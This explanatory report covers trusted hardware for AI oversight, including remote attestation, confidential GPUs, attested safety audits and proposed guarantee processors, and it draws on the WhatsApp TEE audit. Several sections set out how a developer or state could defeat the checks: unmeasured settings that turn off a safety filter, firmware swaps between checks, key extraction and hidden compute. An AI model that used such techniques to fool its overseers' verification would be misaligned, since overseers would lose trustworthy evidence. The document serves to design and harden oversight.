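# Trusted Hardware for AI Oversight: Attestation, Supply Chains and Hardware Security Modules

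## What is trusted hardware, and what would AI oversight ask of it?

Trusted hardware is a chip, or a sealed module with a chip inside, that holds a secret key and uses it to sign statements about which device it is and what software it has loaded. Phones and most modern servers contain such parts. Cloud companies already use the signed statements to persuade customers that nobody at the company can read their data. AI governance researchers would like to use the same kind of statement as evidence that what an AI developer says about its own computing is true.

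Overseers currently have little beyond developers' own accounts of their training runs. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the developers supply the count. An American executive order of October 2023 required similar reports until a later order revoked it in January 2025, and Britain relies on voluntary testing agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the three and finds that none has an independent technical means of checking whether a reported figure is right or whether a developer left out a training run.

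Safety testing has the same weakness. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, so an assessor often cannot learn the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened a bad result. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels infeasible for now. Hardware attestation, the signed statements described above, belongs to the highest level, along with short-notice inspections and destructive testing of sampled machines.

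The newest American arrangement is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will presumably still read logs produced by the companies' own machines.

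In the literature, the prover makes a claim about its computing and the verifier checks it. Signed statements from hardware are only one way to check a claim without relying on the prover's word. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list six ways: security features inside AI chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think the on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but also face "severe security challenges", including untrusted suppliers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that inspectors with enough access to a data centre can often verify claims without new technology. But an inspector who can see everything can also copy a model's weights (the numbers that make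 up a trained model). Few developers or states would agree to that, and a signed statement reveals much less.

### Keys, hashes and the first link

Most of this subject relies on two cryptographic tools, one of which is the hash function. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, commonly 256 bits long. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build two different files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a program or a model without revealing it.

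A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key signed a given message and that nobody has altered the message since. The signature identifies the key but doesn't show that the message is true, so how far to trust the message depends on who could have used the key and for what.

During manufacture, the maker gives each chip its own private key and signs a certificate to confirm that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The signing key has a certificate too, and this chain of certificates ends at a root key that the verifier already holds.

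The first component in a chain of checks has nothing earlier to check it, and engineers call it the root of trust. The *roots of trust* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In practice the root is usually a key and a little start-up code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) explains that engineers want the root in hardware because software and firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) are fairly easy to modify and give an attacker more to target than a small fixed module does.

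When a server powers on, the fixed code loads a larger program, which loads the next, and so on up to the operating system. Under secure boot, each stage checks a signature on the next and refuses to run it if the check fails. Under measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next, called a measurement, and then runs it even if it is unfamiliar. The measurement is more useful to a remote verifier because it identifies the exact version of the firmware, whereas old firmware with a known vulnerability may still carry the maker's valid signature and pass secure boot.

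The record is hard to alter because the measurement register that stores it accepts one operation, "extend", which replaces the current value r with H(r ‖ m), the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement m. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. After three stages the register holds H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃), and a malicious program that loaded second cannot remove its own measurement, m₂, without restarting the machine or breaking the hash function.

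Several kinds of product combine these functions. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small chip, or a function within a larger one, that stores keys and measurement registers for a computer. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the reference text on attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), that a TPM does not take measurements itself and needs another component to supply them. If an attacker has corrupted the first code that supplies measurements, the TPM will sign a false record.

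A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate, physically protected device that stores keys and uses them to sign or decrypt on request, so the keys never leave the device. Banks and certificate authorities have relied on HSMs for decades. Bartock and colleagues treat the TPM as a sort of HSM, but in everyday usage the two terms refer to different things.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects running programs as well as keys. The processor isolates a region of memory, encrypts data sent from the chip to the memory modules, and signs a measurement of the code inside the region. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protect a single application. Newer ones such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that a cloud server's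 hypervisor, the program that runs many virtual machines on one computer, can normally read the memory of all of them. The hypervisor still allocates memory to a confidential virtual machine, but it can read only ciphertext there, though it can still see the pattern of reads and writes. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator, has a comparable mode with its own key and certificates.

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for such protection to hold, from the silicon to the protected software. Engineers try to keep it small. A confidential virtual machine helps by excluding the cloud company's operating system from it.

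### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a server in a developer's data centre is running a safety evaluation that the regulator has reviewed. The regulator's computer sends the server a random number it has never used before, called a nonce. The protected hardware joins the nonce to its measurements, signs the bundle with its attestation key and returns it with the certificates.

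The regulator checks the signature against the device's public key and follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root. It then checks that the bundle contains its own nonce and that the measurements match the hashes it expected. If the signature fails, someone altered the statement or signed it with a different key. If the certificate chain breaks, no recognised manufacturer vouches for the key. A wrong nonce suggests an old statement, perhaps one the server signed before its owner changed the software, and an unfamiliar hash means the measured code differs from what the regulator expected.

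The IETF draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) leaves open whether the party that checks the evidence or the party that relies on the result should pick the nonce. Either choice would work for an overseer, as long as the prover doesn't pick it, because an owner who can predict the nonces can collect signatures in advance.

Technical documents use the terms set out by Birkholz and colleagues. The device is the attester, its signed bundle is evidence, the manufacturer's certificate is an endorsement, and the expected hashes are reference values. The attester is distinct from the prover, the organisation that owns the device, and the scheme works only if the prover cannot make the device sign something false. Birkholz and colleagues also note that a manufacturer typically supplies both the endorsements and the reference values. An overseer who takes both from one company relies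 on that company for the claim that the chip is genuine and for the claim that the firmware is good.

*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, argues that a matching software hash means little until somebody ties it to an audit or to publicly available code, and that a verifier adds no security if nobody looks at the results it logs. It also warns about false alarms, since large AI machines run with almost no spare parts and one bad attestation signal could cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected. An overseer would face this problem early, because bugs will cause some failures and a prover with something to hide will blame bugs for the rest.

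### What an overseer wants to know

Gloria Z gives the example of a company that declares a data centre of 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips) and says it runs only inference (using finished models to produce answers) for a named set of models. The company provides a log in which each entry uses hashes to commit to a model, its inputs and its outputs. The overseer must then establish accuracy, policy adherence and completeness.

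A log is accurate if it describes what the machines did. A dishonest developer might name the wrong model, or overstate the size of one job to hide another. Attestation helps most directly with accuracy, since a measurement ties a machine to particular code. Scher and Thiergart describe a model evaluation inside a TEE that would run only code both sides had approved. A further check would confirm that the weights under test match the weights in deployment.

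Policy adherence means that the work, truthfully described, obeys the rules, for example by using an approved model or having safety filters in place. To check this, the overseer has to read or test the code, because a hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it does what the rules require. Baker and colleagues caution that even if a verifier proves a training run stayed under a set number of operations, the verifier may still not know whether that limit kept anyone safe.

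Completeness means that the declarations leave nothing out, and it is much the hardest of these to establish. Gloria Z calculates that if each GPU in the same data centre performs 10^15 operations per second, the whole site performs 10^19 and a hidden 1% of it performs 10^17. At that rate, a covert project would reach 10^24 operations, a threshold in one draft treaty, in 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months. An overseer who had accounted for 99% of this site, which is small by current standards, could therefore miss the violation.

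That calculation assumes that the overseer knows about the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts from the research group Epoch AI to show that this is far from true. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Another 1.12 million are somewhere in China, and about 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. The data centres that Epoch AI could identify house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI searched for large sites using public sources, so a government with inspectors and intelligence services would surely do better. Still, satellite images become unreliable for sites below about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-class chips), and attestation cannot help with a chip that nobody knows about, because nobody sends it a nonce.

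### Who might cheat

How far an overseer can rely on any of these statements depends on who has the machine. Ansari makes the fair complaint that writing on AI governance often treats "tamper-proof" as a property that a device either has or lacks. Ansari sorts adversaries by their resources.

A firm cutting corners to avoid licence costs or reporting duties will mostly look for logical flaws, such as weakly protected firmware, or rearrange its workloads to look like something else. Signed firmware and strictly enforced secure boot can in principle counter much of this, and high-end accelerators already have both in some form.

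Criminals and rogue employees can go further. Ansari's middle tier consists of well-funded non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions. They can buy equipment that recovers secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, but they can attack only selected devices. Gloria Z considers data-centre workers with physical access to the server. Locked cages and cameras deter these workers, but they belong to the building's owner, so they don't protect against cheating by the owner.

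A state may own the machines, run semiconductor laboratories and have influence over the manufacturer. Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to open and alter thousands of chips, and that the more serious danger is a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or fabrication, which would spread through a whole production run. The cost argument holds for attacks that the state must repeat on every chip, but it is weaker where one success is enough. As Gloria Z notes, whoever holds a device's key, or can certify a new key, can produce valid attestations for any software without having the chip.

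Commercial TEEs are designed for a milder threat. A cloud customer fears the operator's administrators and software, and relies on a third party, a chipmaker with a reputation to protect. Ansari reports that confidential computing (work inside TEEs) generally leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Birkholz and colleagues advise verifiers to consider where a device is, since physical possession makes a number of attacks possible. They note that a machine on one's own premises may deserve trust when the same machine elsewhere does not. In AI oversight, the machine is on the prover's premises. Gloria Z calls extracting keys by tapping the link between processor and memory "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a party to a treaty.

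There may also be no independent chipmaker. The Trusted Computing Group notes that cloud providers increasingly build their own chips, so the company under audit may itself have made the root of trust. The problem is worse between rival states. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) avoid any processor that both sides must trust, because they doubt that anyone can establish such trust in a single component.

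### Resisting tampering, showing it, reacting to it

Tamper-resistant hardware makes a physical attack slow and expensive, for instance by burying the key under layers that are hard to remove. Tamper-evident hardware may be easy to break into, but the attack leaves a trace, such as a broken seal, that an inspector can find later. Tamper-responsive hardware reacts during the attack, usually by erasing its keys. Ansari describes a proposed tamper-responsive design, an enclosure around an AI chip and a small supervising processor, which would wipe its secrets on intrusion and could blow fuses to permanently disable the chip. Its designers concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

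Against states, Ansari would settle for tamper evidence. This is similar to the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot prevent all misuse of a nuclear plant but aim to detect it. Tamper evidence seems the right standard for long-running compliance, provided that inspectors actually visit and that a broken seal has consequences. It works less well for protecting secrets, because someone who copies a signing key in March can use it until an inspector finds the damage in June, and every statement they sign in between looks valid. Erasing the key at the first sign of intrusion avoids this, but a faulty sensor could wipe a machine that nobody touched.

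## Which components could sign a credible report about AI work?

An AI server contains several components that can hold a key and sign statements, but they have access to very different parts of the machine's activity. The best signer available today for a report on one safety test is the confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor (CPU), backed by a statement from each GPU about itself. No product on sale is adequate for a report on a long training run across thousands of machines. Researchers have proposed new record-keeping firmware and a small additional chip, called the guarantee processor, for that job.

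### The candidates

| Component | What it has access to | What it can sign | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine | Its own code and data, including results it computes | A measurement of its starting code, plus a short value that the code chooses | On sale |
| GPU root of trust | The GPU's identity, firmware and security mode | Those facts, but not the work the GPU did | On sale |
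| TPM | Hashes that other components send it | The host's boot record | Common in servers |
| HSM | Whatever an authorised user submits | The same | On sale for decades |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, possibly GPU memory | Nothing about AI work without new firmware | Existing part, proposed new use |
| Server control module | Power use and the state of the circuit board | Nothing about AI work without new firmware | Existing part, proposed new use |
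| On-chip counters | Totals of operations, memory accesses and link traffic | Nothing on their own | Present for debugging |
| Guarantee processor | Data and instructions entering and leaving the GPU | A certificate that the work met a rule | Design stage |

A TPM cannot monitor what the host does after startup. An HSM may protect its key better than any other component in the table, but its signature on a test result would prove only that someone with access had the result signed. Both are more useful in supporting roles. For example, an auditor might keep its keys in an HSM.

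*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes the network card as the most promising existing part for outsiders to modify. Current cards carry up to 800 gigabits per second, have programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can read a GPU's memory directly. Amazon already puts its own cards into Nvidia's racks, so substitution is practical. A card could also record which machines are working together. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that this information would help check a developer's claims about how much computing a training run used. But the card cannot directly observe traffic that stays on the links between GPUs inside one server.

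The server control module, a plug-in board that manages the machine, is easier to replace because the GPU's speed depends on it less. It already has access to power readings. But Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could feed it false data more easily because it sits away from the main data path.

### What the GPU can vouch for

Nvidia Confidential Computing extends the protected region from the CPU to the GPU. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and no software, firmware or host system can read it. The GPU starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that the hardware prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

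The CPU and GPU also need a private way to exchange data, because the CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory and an ordinary device cannot read it. Nvidia usually solves this with a "bounce buffer". The virtual machine encrypts data with a key it shares with the GPU and leaves it in ordinary memory, where anybody on the machine could copy it. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it internally. A newer standard, TDISP, lets the two devices communicate directly over an encrypted connection, but the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it.

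This establishes that a genuine GPU is running known firmware in a protected mode, but not what the GPU computed. An on-chip controller, the GPU System Processor, reportedly has access to everything inside the GPU, so it could in principle keep a record of the work. However, only Nvidia can sign new firmware for that controller, and Petrie and Aarne note that outside auditors would find it hard to verify firmware on a proprietary chip.

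### How many GPUs one protected region can hold

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that GPU confidential computing did not yet support work spread over several GPUs. Ansari relied on Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, who wrote a year earlier in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that Nvidia had suggested adding this support in its next generation. Nvidia has since done so.

The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has a partial version, a mode for eight-GPU servers called Protected PCIe after the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. This mode leaves NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted, according to an answer on Nvidia's developer forum (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*). The newer Blackwell chips have encryption hardware for NVLink. Nvidia's driver notes at first described a mode with one Blackwell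 GPU per confidential virtual machine, but a forum user later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with a newer driver. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports training and inference runs on eight B200 GPUs with encrypted links.

Nvidia supports eight GPUs in one server, and outsiders have tested this setup. VentureBeat reports that the version of Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, announced at the CES trade show in 2026 encrypts every connection across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack. The 72-GPU figure is Nvidia's own specification. Nvidia describes the platform's chips as in full production.

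Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the direct route by which a network card normally moves data into a GPU's memory. Data moving between servers has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. TDISP could remove this detour once compatible hardware and drivers exist for GPUs and network cards together.

O'Gara and colleagues say that frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. That many chips would occupy 12,500 separate protected regions on eight-GPU servers, and about 1,400 even on 72-GPU racks, and someone would have to combine all those attestations into one claim. So Ansari's conclusion that TEEs suit bounded tasks better than whole frontier training runs still holds after the correction. Those bounded tasks can now be substantial, since Asad and Grunseid served a model with 397 billion parameters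 from a single server.

### A safety test, from launch to signature

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a named model achieved a certain score on a named safety test. The developer won't show anybody the weights, and the auditor won't show the developer the questions, because the developer could train the model on them. To keep both secret, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading the model, the audit code and the test data into a TEE, running the test there, and publishing the attested result in a public registry. Its prototype ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model. The steps below give the details for a current Nvidia server with an Intel processor.

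The developer and the auditor first agree on a program to administer the test. Both read its source code, build it and note m, the measurement that the processor should report when the program starts. The developer encrypts the weights W and publishes their hash H(W), and the auditor does the same for the test T, publishing H(T). Neither can then substitute a different file without changing the hash.

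The developer's server starts the program in a confidential virtual machine. Intel TDX hashes the starting code and signs a "quote" containing the hash and a nonce from the auditor. The program also requests a signed report from each GPU on its firmware and mode. Nvidia's remote attestation service can compare the CPU and GPU evidence with a manifest of expected hashes, which is convenient for a cloud customer. An overseer might prefer to make the comparison itself, since otherwise Nvidia supplies the chip and the expected values and also judges the match. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia also supports checks at sites with no outside connection.

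If the evidence is in order, the developer releases the key for the weights and the auditor releases the key for the test, both in a form that only this virtual machine can use. The program decrypts both files, hashes them and stops if either hash differs from the published one. This check is essential because the weights arrive after the TEE is measured. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which describes a scheme for checking AI assessments of funding applications, explains that the measurement covers the TEE's initial code and configuration. The signed measurement therefore covers the weights only indirectly, through the agreed program that hashes them.

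The program then sends the weights and questions to the GPUs over the encrypted PCIe connection, and the GPUs exchange intermediate results over encrypted NVLink. The server's owner can observe that a job is running and roughly how much data it moves, but has no readable copy of the questions. When the test ends, the program has a score s and a full transcript L. It combines them with the auditor's nonce n, the agreed test settings c (the prompts, the number of attempts and so on) and the GPU reports G:

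d = H(n ‖ H(W) ‖ H(T) ‖ H(c) ‖ s ‖ H(L) ‖ H(G))

Finally, the program asks the CPU for a fresh quote and places d in the field that the quote leaves free for software. One signature then covers m, which identifies the program, and d, which commits to what the program did. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses the same construction for deployed systems. Its measured program is an open-source safety filter wrapped around a private AI agent, and d is the hash of a user's input and the agent's response. The user gets a new attestation with every answer, whereas the audit produces one for the whole test.

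The auditor checks the CPU's signature and follows its certificates to Intel, then checks the GPU reports in the same way, following their certificates to Nvidia. It compares m with the value both sides noted at the start, and recomputes d from the nonce, the published hashes, the settings, the claimed score and the hashes of the transcript and GPU reports. If the developer has raised the score, d will not match. A different model would change H(W), and a program that skipped the hard questions would have a different m.

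The developer, in turn, may worry that the auditor's secret questions are designed to extract the model. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to something as short as "pass" or "fail", and having the program let the test run the model but not read individual weights. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. So a frontier developer has already tried something like this arrangement, though voluntarily.

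### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown by running the same jobs on one server with confidential mode on and off. Arithmetic inside the GPU was almost as fast in both modes, and the delays came from communication. The CPU sends instructions to the GPU over an encrypted channel, which added about 12 microseconds to each launch. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per step, each step took 2.4 times as long with confidential mode on. When the program bundled the whole step into one launch, the slowdown fell to 4%. Encrypting NVLink also reduced its bandwidth by roughly 10 to 18%. Better software cannot recover that bandwidth, although it can send less traffic.

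With well-configured software, throughput when serving a large model fell by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. It fell by around 14% for short answers, and by 30 to 40% when the software lacked the right patches. Nvidia's own tests on the newer B300 found losses of 1% to 7.5%. A safety test that takes a few percent longer is not much of a burden, so the slowdown is a poor reason to refuse one.

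Training had a higher overhead, about 10 to 13% on eight GPUs, and one configuration using lower-precision numbers took 24% longer. On a billion-dollar training run, a 10% overhead would add $100 million. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which would probably increase the overhead. They also assumed the system was secure and measured only its overhead.

### Certificates for everything a cluster runs

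The signed test covers one job that the developer chose to show. Baker and colleagues propose hardware-backed workload certificates for all the others. Their scheme assumes that the chips have secure boot that an owner cannot secretly disable, so approved system software always runs beneath the developer's code.

When loading a job, the developer declares in a fixed format whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, training data and user data. The system software checks this declaration against the code and data in use. During training, for example, GPUs repeatedly combine their results in an operation called all-reduce, so that traffic should involve the weights. Checking only the files that leave the cluster would not be enough, because a developer could hide forbidden weights in a harmless-looking output.

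The software can then test the declared model against the rules. If the verifier wants to keep the tests secret, it can run them in a TEE, or the software can sign a log of the data for the verifier to examine later. Either way, the chips issue a signed certificate for the job.

A developer could still hide a certificate it didn't like. One way to detect this is to keep a counter, in storage the owner cannot edit, that goes up with every certificate. The verifier requests the count with a fresh nonce and compares it with the number of certificates it has received. Another way is to record the GPU-hours behind each certificate. A site with 10,000 GPUs has 7.2 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month, so a missing job would leave a gap in the total, provided the verifier knows how many GPUs there are and how much of the time they were in use.

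Baker and colleagues also consider a mixed cluster, in which chips that keep no records could pass data or instructions to compliant ones. To prevent this, each chip could require proof that its neighbours run the same protocol, and the controlling CPU could list every member of the cluster in the certificate.

Parts of such a reporting system already exist. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, in which hardware keys sign a record of the software at startup and a temporary key signs the code and data that follow. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. Verification is harder if the developer doesn't hand over the logs, and Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to identify the real weights and data when a developer is trying to disguise them. The first useful certificates will probably come from developers who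 aren't trying to disguise their weights or data.

### Counting operations on the chip

Rules that set a threshold on the number of operations need a trustworthy count. The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and link traffic. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest route to on-chip metering and also the weakest against a determined owner, because the designers meant them for debugging and firmware can access them. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode deliberately disables detailed GPU profiling and some timers because they could leak protected data. New firmware might read the counters internally and sign a total, but Nvidia would have to write it.

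Ansari also describes a design by Petrie that spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that falls with every authorised computation, and shuts down the logic it controls when the allowance runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would together use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that so few transistors leave room for defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Ansari would reuse the existing counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, but for treaties would prefer a guarantee processor in its own enclosure.

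### The guarantee processor

Baker and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty with on-chip verification to the fact that the same chip does the AI work and attests to it. Buyers pay for speed, so speed tends to take priority over security, and a flaw in the silicon usually remains until somebody replaces the chip. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

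Petrie and colleagues would instead put a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure, between the chip and the outside world. In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions pass through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The processor could also sample the GPU's memory and measure its power use. It would check a rule on the spot and sign a certificate stating, for example, that a training run stayed below a set number of operations. The weights and the exact count would stay with the developer.

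The processor has to be small and open because the verifier may distrust both the AI chip and its maker. A GPU is too complex to audit thoroughly, and its design is a trade secret. A simple processor that doesn't need to compete on speed can have a public design, which inspectors could compare with scans of randomly chosen units.

The guarantee processor doesn't need to repeat all of the GPU's work. A Blackwell chip contains 192 similar computing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor should be able to double-check the work of one, using roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Suppose it recomputes a random 1/192 of all results, and the GPU cannot predict which ones. If k results are false, the chance that it checks none of them is (191/192)^k, which is 59% for 100 false results but about 0.5% for 1,000. A checker of this size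 would therefore almost certainly catch large-scale falsification, though it could easily miss a single altered number.

This conflicts somewhat with the wish for a small chip. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1/192 of that is still about 10^13, far more than the open-source security processors that Petrie and colleagues recommend as a starting point can perform. The design would probably need a separate arithmetic unit, which would give the auditors more to inspect.

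Where the processor sits also affects how much computing power it needs. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these streams would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the GPU's own. The slower traffic at the network card is much easier to handle, which is part of the card's appeal. However, Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks outside devices from reading GPU memory, so a network card could not inspect that memory with the mode on unless Nvidia changed it.

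To count operations across many GPUs, the processors have to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one GPU performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each added the incoming total to its own, the first GPU would report 5,000 operations instead of the correct 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, every message carries a list with a separate entry for each GPU, and the receiver keeps the highest value it has received for each. For a million GPUs, the list would be about 30 megabytes.

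A developer might also split one large run into several and feed the results of each into the next as if they were ordinary outside data. The processor could refuse large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had examined the data or its hash was already several months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations in total would take more than two years.

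### How ready the pieces are

Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspection are deployable. Remote attestation with commercial TEEs is near-term. Attesting AI workloads in TEEs, on-chip metering, guarantee processors and attestation that could withstand a hostile state all require research and development. Proof of training, in which a verifier replays logged segments of a run, does too. A scheme in which several governments must sign before a large run can start is speculative.

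Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. The rating for Nvidia's TEE now looks too low. Ansari called scale its central limitation, but scale no longer limits a safety test that fits on one server, so "near-term" would be fairer. This doesn't change the finding about treaties, because a treaty also has to cover large training runs, and the owner of the machines may be a state that is prepared to attack them.

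Hardware built into AI chips would take years to reach wide use. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering and a further 4 years to deploy it widely. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Governments could require such hardware because few companies can make advanced chips, but that number may grow in the meantime. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. They thought add-on parts, such as a modified network card, would be quicker because these could also be installed in servers that are already running.

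## What does a valid attestation leave unproved?

If the chip is genuine, the signature is not forged and every check passes, the overseer knows which software a particular machine started with, but could still be wrong about what the machine did. The measurement may have missed a setting, the software may have changed after launch, or the approved program may have been bad from the start. Even if that machine ran as expected, there may be others that the overseer doesn't know about.

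### Settings that the measurement misses

The best evidence on missed settings comes from WhatsApp. Meta wanted to offer AI summaries of private messages without being able to read the messages, so it runs the models in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs attached. A user's phone connects only if the attestation passes its check. Before launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for flaws and gave it the full source code. The auditors assumed that the attackers might be Meta staff with access to the servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them high severity.

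One serious flaw involved environment variables, the settings an operating system passes to programs as they start. The virtual machine read some of these from a file supplied by the host computer, and the measurement did not cover that file. Someone at Meta with access to the host could have used the file to run their own code inside the protected machine, and phones would still have received the correct hash. The auditors found a similar gap in the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have supplied false tables and gained access to protected memory, again without changing the measurement.

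Other flaws were in the attestation checks. The virtual machine turned on the GPU's confidential mode but never requested the GPU's signed report, so a device posing as a GPU could have copied the data. Phones accepted the version number that AMD's firmware reported for itself instead of reading the version in AMD's certificate, so an attacker with old, vulnerable firmware could have claimed to be up to date.

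None of this required breaking any cryptography. Trail of Bits concludes in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that developers must either measure every piece of data a TEE loads or treat it as hostile, and expects the same mistakes in other TEE systems. Gloria Z also thinks incomplete measurement may be the most likely way for such systems to fail, and adds feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) and launch arguments to the data that must be measured. A developer could keep a safety filter in the measured code and turn it off with an unmeasured flag.

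Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues the audit found before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones. That is a good record, but Meta had asked for the audit and needed users to trust its servers. An overseer can't count on the same cooperation from a developer who benefits from leaving flaws unfixed.

### Changes after launch

Intel TDX takes its launch measurement while creating a virtual machine, as *PAL*M* (2026) describes. An attacker who later takes over the kernel, the core of the operating system, could alter programs or configuration files without changing that measurement.

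Repeated attestation can still miss changes made to a virtual machine after it starts. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes Targon, a network that runs jobs on other people's machines and makes every virtual machine attest again about every 72 minutes. Each new report confirms that the virtual machine is still there and that the GPU is still in its protected mode. But the report contains the same launch measurement as before, so it would not expose code altered in memory after launch.

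An owner might also swap a chip's firmware between checks. Baker and colleagues suggest either a counter that rises with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware, or queries sent at random times with a deadline too short for a swap. The queries need a live connection, which may be unacceptable at a site that keeps its machines off outside networks. A firmware update could instead remove the option to turn off secure boot, though vendors who tried this left exploitable flaws.

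Meta now loads its applications after the virtual machine launches and measures them as they load. The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a small program inside the virtual machine, the attestation agent, which checks each application package against the approved hashes. The agent includes the results in a report that the processor signs anew for every connection. This lets Meta update an application without rebuilding the base system. However, the hardware now measures only the base system, and the measurement of everything else depends on the agent. Hess and colleagues, who reviewed an early plan for this design, warned that a malicious application that broke out of its container, the walled-off space in which it runs, could produce reports with false measurements.

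Control-flow attestation is a more ambitious approach that attests the path a program takes while it runs. The verifier prepares a map of every legitimate jump from one block of code to another. The device records the jumps the program actually makes, and the verifier looks for any that are not on the map. An attacker who exploits a bug to redirect the program leaves an illegal jump in the record, even though the stored code and its hash have not changed.

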